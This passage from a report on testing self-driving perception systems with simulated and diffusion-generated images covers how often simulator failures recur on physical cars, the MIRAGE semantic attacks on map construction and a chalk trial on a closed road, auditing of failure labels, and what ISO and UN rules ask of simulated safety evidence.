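|---|---|---|
| **Noise** | 45 of 60 (75%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| **Blur** | 54 of 75 (72%) | 62 of 75 (83%) |
| **Drawn-on weather** | 56 of 60 (93%) | 53 of 60 (88%) |
| **Brightness, contrast and saturation** | 27 of 45 (60%) | 38 of 45 (84%) |
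| **Compression, pixelation and distortion** | 15 of 45 (33%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| **Adversarial pattern** | 32 of 36 (89%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |

Similar totals can hide disagreements about individual tests. The physical car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 corruption tests that Stocco and colleagues list as passed in the simulator. Their tables, taken together, suggest that about 18 of the 199 simulator failures did not recur on the physical car. The simulator and the car therefore gave the same result in about 85% of the 285 corruption tests, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. These figures are approximate because the number of passed simulator runs differs by a few laps between the published tables.

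The physical car failed about 91% of the tests that failed in the simulator, compared with 72% of all corruption tests, so a simulator failure was informative. Simulator passes were less reliable predictors of the car's results. Severity was also harder to predict, and the severity scores matched in only 58% of cases. Some of these mismatches may be due to chance, because each test was a single lap, which doesn't show how much results vary between laps.

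With the adversarial pattern, by contrast, all 22 failures on the physical track had also occurred in the simulator, but ten simulator failures did not recur on the track. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise and variety in real images weaken the attack. The simulator and the track used separately trained networks, which may also explain the difference.

Judging the networks by their steering commands alone would have hidden much of the gap between simulation and the real world. On unaltered laps, the distributions of steering commands did not differ significantly between the two, but the cars' positions on the road did. The physical car drove less smoothly and made sharper corrections.

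Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem of separate networks by testing the same two driving systems in four settings. One system was a network trained on recordings from a real room to steer from camera images. The other used lidar to find obstacles and a conventional program to plan a path around them. The settings were a simulator, a small physical car, and two that mixed real and simulated parts. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves but receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, it receives real sensor data with virtual objects added.

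Neither system failed on an easy course. The table shows failed runs on a harder course in the same room and on a track in a room new to the camera network.

| System and course | Simulator | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera, hard course** | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| **Lidar, hard course** | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| **Camera, new room** | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
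| **Lidar, new room** | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator both produced false failures and missed real ones. The camera network had five failures in simulation that never happened on the real course, probably because it was trained on real images and the simulated ones looked different. In the new room, the network failed every real run but had no failures in simulation. The researchers suggest that the simulator's static visuals did not reproduce the change in surroundings that caused the real failures.

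The lidar system's failures that occurred only in reality were traced to perception. When its planner received the obstacles' true positions, the system completed all eight runs both in the simulator and in reality. Its simulated path then stayed much closer to the real one, although the simulated car turned left in a circle with a radius 45% too small. Simulating movement accurately still matters, but the simulator's main fault here was that its lidar data was too clean.

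Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real world in every row, which supports adding generated objects to real sensor data instead of generating the whole scene. However, the samples are too small to show that the failure rates are equal. Four failures in eight runs are consistent with a true failure rate from about 22% to 78%. Mixed reality also needs a physical car and can't run thousands of tests in parallel.

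### Shadows and wet roads from a diffusion model

Simulated worlds differ from images altered by a search in a generator's latent space. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies such images with a tool called MIRAGE. The tool targets online map construction, in which software uses a car's cameras to work out the road's edges, lane dividers and crossings as the car drives.

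MIRAGE encodes real camera images in a diffusion model's latent space. It perturbs the codes, adds some noise and runs only the last 6 of 20 denoising steps, so that most of the scene survives. The diffusion model also receives the true road layout, which is meant to keep the road's edges in place. Another network can steer the changes towards shadows or wet surfaces. MIRAGE repeats this process to search for changes that make the mapping software's output worse.

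In 100 scenes, MIRAGE reduced the average number of road boundaries that the software detected from 8.14 to 3.44. When MIRAGE was used to make the software detect false boundaries instead, the average rose from about 9.0 to 10.9. Ordinary pixel perturbations made the software miss more real boundaries than MIRAGE did, but failed to make it detect false ones.

Two vision-language models judged 80% and 84% of MIRAGE's images realistic, compared with 96.5% and 98.5% of the unaltered images and 52% and 28% of the pixel-attacked ones. Wang and colleagues used no human raters. The two models ranked these groups in the same order but agreed on individual images only slightly more than chance would predict. More importantly, they were asked whether each image looked realistic, not whether the road's edges were still visible in the right places. If the diffusion model has faded an edge, mapping software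 may be right to leave it out.

They also compared the altered images with the original photographs, not with images the diffusion model had rebuilt without a perturbation. Some of the lost detections could therefore come from the rebuilding itself. Running the model with the perturbation set to zero would separate the two effects.

Part of the case for real-world relevance is that the same software makes similar mistakes on unaltered recordings. It missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 samples, though most errors were minor. In the 50 samples with the most missed elements, a path planner using the resulting map left the road 24% of the time. MIRAGE's boundary removal caused the planner to leave the road in 52% of randomly chosen scenes. The comparison shows that such mistakes occur naturally, but not that they occur in the particular scenes MIRAGE produced, or how often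 shadows like MIRAGE's appear on real roads.

### Chalk on a closed road

Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect physically, on a private road closed to traffic. They recorded the road and used MIRAGE to design two patterns for its surface, one to hide road markings and boundaries and one to create false ones. They then copied the rough outlines onto the road in chalk, recorded it again and ran the mapping software on the new footage.

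The results broadly matched the predictions. One pattern stopped the software from detecting the central divider, and the other made it report a pedestrian crossing and a fragment of a boundary, neither of which existed. Both effects were weaker than in the digital images, where the hiding pattern had removed every road element.

The trial tested one pattern for each aim on one stretch of road. Wang and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and it can't supply a failure rate, since even a pattern that works only one time in twenty could succeed on its first attempt. The trial also didn't compare MIRAGE's patterns with arbitrary chalk marks, so it doesn't show that MIRAGE's design was responsible for the results. The original and chalk recordings were made at different times of day, which may also have affected the software.

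The trial shows that the software can make such an error when the change is on the road itself and reaches the software through a real camera. It doesn't show whether a vehicle would have left its lane, because the software processed recorded footage and wasn't steering the car. It also doesn't show that natural shadows cause the same error, because the pattern was drawn.

### Can a pixel perturbation pass through a camera?

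Physical trials of this kind are harder for pixel perturbations because these usually cover the whole frame, including the sky, and can't be printed onto a street. Even on the physical track, Stocco and colleagues added their adversarial pattern to the frames after the camera had recorded them. They also added fog and snow digitally, so the results show how a real car reacts to altered data but not how it drives in real fog.

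If someone printed a perturbation on a surface, the printer and camera would change it. Suppose the perturbation raises and lowers alternate pixels by 8 in a chessboard pattern. If the lens blurs the image so that each recorded pixel is the average of a 2 × 2 block, the changes cancel out and the pattern disappears. A patch that brightens the whole block by 8 would survive. The pattern's size in the image also changes as the camera approaches, so fine detail that works at one distance may disappear at another.

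Software filters can partly test this. Wang and colleagues applied three filters to images designed to hide road boundaries. JPEG compression discards fine detail, a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean the image. The table gives the average number of boundaries detected per scene, which was 8.14 for unaltered images.

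| Alteration | No filter | JPEG | Median filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel perturbation** | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| **MIRAGE** | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |

The median filter restored about 81% of the detections lost to the pixel perturbation but only 36% of those lost to MIRAGE, even though the pixel budget was 0.1, about three times the common 8/255. Compression alone restored just over half of the detections lost to the pixel perturbation, so such a perturbation can partly survive some processing. An attacker could also search for a pattern that withstands these filters. DiffPure was much more effective against MIRAGE's false boundaries, removing about 78% of the added detections.

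None of these filters reproduces the effects of printing, changing light or a lens, and neither Stocco and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues printed a small pixel perturbation and photographed it. Some adversarial patterns can survive printing, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which printed patches on the road misled lane-centring software. But such a patch covers a limited area and can use strong contrast, so its success doesn't show that a faint perturbation of a whole image would also survive.

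### Which failures have carried over?

Few studies report the results needed to tell directly whether failures on generated data occur in the real world. Of the 235 studies reviewed by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Eight reported pass or fail results or how often a driver had to take over. A generator can score well on image similarity even if no one has checked whether failures on its images also happen in reality.

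The best evidence that failures carry over comes from lane keeping, where about nine in ten simulator failures under strong, visible corruptions recurred on the small car. However, the corruptions were digital both in the simulator and on the real car, and nobody has shown that the rate applies to full-size vehicles. Adversarial steering patterns carried over less often. Failures caused by unfamiliar simulated images did not carry over in any of the camera network's five runs, and overly clean sensor data hid real failures. The chalk trial shows only that scene changes found in a diffusion model can have an effect in the real world. None of these experiments shows that faint, whole-image perturbations survive printing and capture by a camera.

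A team can estimate the rate for its own system by restaging a random sample of reported failures with real sensors. If 15 of 20 recur, the true share is probably between 53% and 89%. The team also has to restage some passes, which takes more work because there are usually many more of them. To choose among them, Stocco and colleagues measured how much a network's steering predictions varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off, and selected the simulator passes with above-median variation. Repeating those 42 tests on the track would have found 21 of the 25 failures that occurred only there and saved about 13 hours of driving.

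## How far can such tests count as safety evidence?

If developers restage a generated failure in front of a real camera and it recurs, they have found a fault. A manufacturer seeking approval for a vehicle has to go further and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Results on perturbed images can support different claims in that argument, and some of these claims depend far more than others on correct labels and on how the images were chosen.

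### Three claims a test may support

The most modest claim is that a particular failure exists. One image is enough to support it if people agree on what the image shows, however bad the rest of the tool's output is. In Maryam and colleagues' test of the diffusion model on house numbers, the 4 confirmed failures out of 95 would be more than enough. They needn't be typical house numbers, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that the classifier always reads such digits correctly.

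To show that a fix works, developers compare the system before and after retraining. Repeating the old failures proves little if the developers trained on them, so they need to run a new search with the same settings. But the new search stops at different images, and the share whose original labels are still correct may change. Suppose the tool reports 100 failures before the fix and 50 after it. If people confirm the labels for 80% of the first set and 40% of the second, true failures have fallen from 80 to 20, a bigger improvement than the tool reported. If they confirm 40% and then 80%, the number of true failures has stayed at 40. The images must also cover the fault that the developers meant to fix, though they needn't represent all driving.

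The claim that a failure rate is below some limit needs the most support. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, on images that represent the conditions of use. The labels must also be extremely reliable. If the perturbation changed the true class of 1% of the images, but the labels and the system's answers stayed the same, about 300 of the 30,000 passes are actually errors, and the real failure rate is 100 times the claimed limit.

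| Claim | Labels that must be right | How to choose the images |
|---|---|---|
| **This failure exists** | The label of the failing image | In any way |
| **This fix works** | Enough failures and passes, before and after, to compare true error rates | By a new search with the same settings, covering the fault |
| **The failure rate is below a limit** | Nearly all, with an error rate well below the limit | At random from the conditions of use, or with known weights |

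### An audit of 10,000 images

An invented example shows how human checks can correct a failure rate. Developers start with 10,000 seed images that the classifier labelled correctly and make one perturbed image from each. The classifier changes its answer on 800 of the perturbed images, which the tool reports as failures, and keeps its answer on the other 9,200, which pass. People then check a random sample of 200 failures and 300 passes. Each checked failure represents 800/200 = 4 images, and each checked pass represents 9,200/300, or about 31.

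| Tool's result | What people find | Images checked | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | Label kept, so a true failure | 90 | 360 |
| **Failure** | Class changed, and the classifier named it correctly | 80 | 320 |
| **Failure** | Unrecognisable | 30 | 120 |
| **Pass** | Label kept, so a correct answer | 270 | 8,280 |
| **Pass** | Class changed, but the classifier kept its old answer | 12 | 368 |
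| **Pass** | Unrecognisable | 18 | 552 |

Excluding the 672 unrecognisable images leaves 9,328 valid ones. The classifier was wrong on 728 of these (7.8%), of which 360 were among the reported failures and 368 among the passes.

The tool's raw failure rate of 8.0% (800 out of 10,000) looks about right only because two mistakes nearly cancel. It includes 440 reports that weren't true failures and leaves out 368 errors that the tool counted as passes. About half of the classifier's errors were therefore among the passes, which most testers never check.

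Checking only the reported failures would make the estimate worse. The developers would find that 45% of the reports were real and lower the rate to 360 out of 10,000, or 3.6%. Each check would be accurate, but the estimate would still include all the mistakes that made the classifier look better than it was, with none left to offset them.

The samples also leave a good deal of uncertainty. The 95% margins are

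true failures among the reports: 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) × 800 ≈ 55

missed failures among the passes: 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300) × 9,200 ≈ 204

The combined margin is √(55² + 204²), or about 211, so the total number of errors is probably between 517 and 939. That is 5.5% to 10.1% of the valid images, if we treat their number as exact. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the passes, where each of the 12 missed failures represents about 31 images. The simple formula is slightly inaccurate with so few cases, and a better one gives a range of about 210 to 630 missed failures. People would have to check about 1,200 passes to halve the margin of 204.

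Checkers' mistakes also matter more among the passes. If checkers misread 2% of the ordinary images there as another class, they would add about 170 false errors to the estimate of 368. Mixing some unaltered images into the audit would show how often this happens.

Ignoring the passes does the most harm when developers compare two versions of a system. Suppose they add the 800 reported failures to the training data under their inherited labels. The retrained classifier now gives the inherited label to the 320 images that had changed class, which it used to classify correctly, and otherwise behaves as before. On the same 10,000 images, the tool now reports 480 failures instead of 800. An audit of the reported failures alone would find 75% of them real, up from 45%, so the test would seem to have improved too. Yet errors have risen from 728 to 1,048, or 11.2% of the valid images. Adversarial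 training had a similar effect on Tramèr and colleagues' digit classifiers.

Even a perfect audit of these images wouldn't show how often failures would occur on the road. The failure rate in the test depends on how intensive the search is, and changing the step size alone can alter it greatly. Testers can weight failures in frost or rain by how often such weather occurs, but they can't do this for a latent search, because nobody knows how often a camera would record the image that a given code produces. The margin of 211 reflects only chance in which images people checked, so it doesn't account for this problem.

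### What the rules ask of simulated evidence

Two ISO standards documents cover the safety argument for a vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448, concerns hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance, even if no part is broken, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in glare. This first edition should still be current in December 2026, because the planned second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was only a working draft in July.

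ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. However, its scope statement excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, and a diffusion model that makes test images seems to be such a tool.

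The public summaries of these two documents do not mention label validity or adversarially altered data, but they are too short to show what the full documents contain. An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO circulated before publication, has a clause on data where rules about labels would fit.

The UN's published rules on driver assistance go into more detail about simulation. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Its annex on virtual testing, which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, recommends that manufacturers:

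- record where the data for validating a simulation came from, and trace every result to the software version that produced it
- compare the system's behaviour in virtual and physical tests, for example its detection rate or the moment it starts to brake
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add suitable safety margins
- describe how much random models vary, and make sure that they can repeat a run exactly
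- collect all this in a "simulation handbook", which an assessor may audit

For a diffusion model, repeating a run exactly means storing the random starting noise as well as the prompt and the settings.

The annex's recommendations don't mention label validity or adversarially altered data. They do call for complete, accurate and consistent data, which could include labels, but the main check is whether virtual and physical tests agree. A generator could pass this check on 50 ordinary track scenarios, and a search could then use it to produce images unlike any of the 50. The annex recommends choosing enough validation scenarios to justify confidence in others, but a search for failures can easily reach the scenarios where that confidence is least justified.

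Physical tests have much stricter requirements for what is in the scene. In Regulation 171's test with a crossing pedestrian, the dummy must move at 5 km/h or at most 0.4 km/h slower, and the test must be set up so that a car that didn't brake would hit the dummy within 20 cm of the middle of the car's front. EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles require dummies and other stand-ins to have the characteristics relevant to the vehicle's sensors. This is close to a rule about label preservation, but it applies to objects on a test track.

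The same EU rules, in their 2022 wording, allow simulation, especially for scenarios that are hard to create on a track or in traffic. The manufacturer must show that the simulation is valid for the scenario and that its results match physical tests. Approval can't rest on simulation alone, and the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. The rules also require perception systems to withstand sensor malfunctions and bad weather. A perturbed image may imitate either, but the provisions on simulation and testing don't mention adversarial searches or the validity of labels. The EU has since amended the annex containing these provisions, according to EUR-Lex.

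In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted identical rules on fully automated driving under two treaties, one from 1958 and one from 1998, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives members of the 1958 treaty six months to object, so their version can't take effect before the end of January 2027. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, members of the 1998 treaty, including the United States, are expected to start bringing such rules into national law after the vote.

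The new rules require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests and submit a safety case, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A late amendment to the text put to the vote under the 1998 treaty, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. Elliot London, who works for a company that sells simulation software, adds in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft required manufacturers to explain discrepancies between simulated and real results but set no particular level of fidelity.

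These accounts of the UN rules don't mention label validity or adversarially altered data either, though a summary could easily omit such a detail. The forum's experts are writing a guidance document with examples of suitable evidence, and planned to submit a revised version in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). An example about generated images would fit well there, because the rules leave much to the manufacturer's own argument. A meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

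### Should an assessor accept the results?

The main argument for accepting tests on generated data is that some hazards are too dangerous to stage and too rare to wait for. Testers can't send a child running in front of a car, for example. They can use a dummy, but it is also an imitation, and they can only try a limited number of poses, clothes and lighting conditions. A generator can vary all of these easily. If people confirm that a generated image shows a child and the detector misses it, the developers should investigate, because ignoring the result could leave a real fault in the car.

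The main argument against counting such tests as safety evidence is that the developer usually controls the generator, the search and the validator, and can get a low failure count by making any of them weaker. A team may do this without being dishonest, if it stops improving its search once it finds few failures, or chooses a validator that rejects strange images because they look like bad data. Suppose the validator in the invented audit removes all 440 false alarms but also 40% of the true failures. The tool would then report 216 failures in 10,000 tests, or 2.2%, although the classifier was wrong on 7.8% of the valid images.

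This objection mostly concerns good results. Developers have little reason to invent failures in their own product, so a failure that people have confirmed is credible whoever found it. They do have a reason if they later claim to have fixed those failures, because a high initial count makes the improvement look larger. A low failure count always serves the developer's interest, so it needs independent checks.

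Existing rules give outsiders some power to make such checks. Under the 2022 EU rules, the approval authority chooses the combinations of speed, target position and other conditions for testing the vehicle. The annex to Regulation 171 allows an assessor to test the complete simulation tool and to ask for tests to be repeated if virtual and physical results don't match. But it recommends that assessors not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team's expertise with their own.

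For generated images, an outside assessor could choose the seeds, run a second search on the finished system and draw the sample of images that people check. The second search is the most valuable, because an audit of the developer's images can't reveal failures that a weak search missed. If the assessor's search finds many more true failures with the same amount of computing, the developer's low count is better evidence of a weak search than of a safe system.

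Assessors would be right to exclude images found by adversarial search from any claim about failure rates. Randomly generated images can support such a claim in principle, but only if the generator produces each condition with a known frequency and the system fails on generated images about as often as on real ones. Few studies have compared those failure rates, and a generator is hardest to check on the rare events for which it is most useful.

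### What a test report should disclose

A reader who sees only "800 failures in 10,000 tests" can't tell whether the system made 360 errors, 728 or some other number. The problems in the audit and the developer's freedom to choose the tools suggest what else a report should contain.

| Disclosure | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| **The claim, and the exact versions of the system, generator and validator** | Retraining changes where the search stops, so old audit results may no longer apply |
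| **The source of the expected labels, and who checked the seeds** | A seed's label may have been wrong before the perturbation |
| **The search method, its limits and its stopping rule** | A different step size can change the failure count completely |
| **The number of images at every stage, including rejected and abandoned ones** | True failures may be among the images that the developers discarded |
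| **Human checks of both failures and passes, with margins of error** | Checking only the failures hides cases in which the system wrongly kept its answer |
| **The question people answered, and how the developers treated disagreements** | Hints and discarded images can raise the share of labels that seem to survive |
| **The validator's error rates, and any data or models it shares with the system** | A validator with the same weaknesses rejects true failures |
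| **The results of restaging failures and passes with real sensors** | A correct label doesn't show that the failure occurs outside the generated data |
| **Who ran the search and chose the images for checking** | A low failure count is more convincing if the developer didn't control every step |

Developers should also keep every final image, including those that passed, which search programs often discard, and the settings needed to reproduce it. Publishing all the failing images could help attackers, so a developer might show the complete set only to the assessor and publish the counts and a random selection.

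Human checks of simple images can be quick. If three people each spend ten seconds on every one of the 500 images in the invented audit, the work takes a little over four hours in total. Checking a driving sequence takes longer because someone has to confirm each relevant object's position and movement as well as its class.
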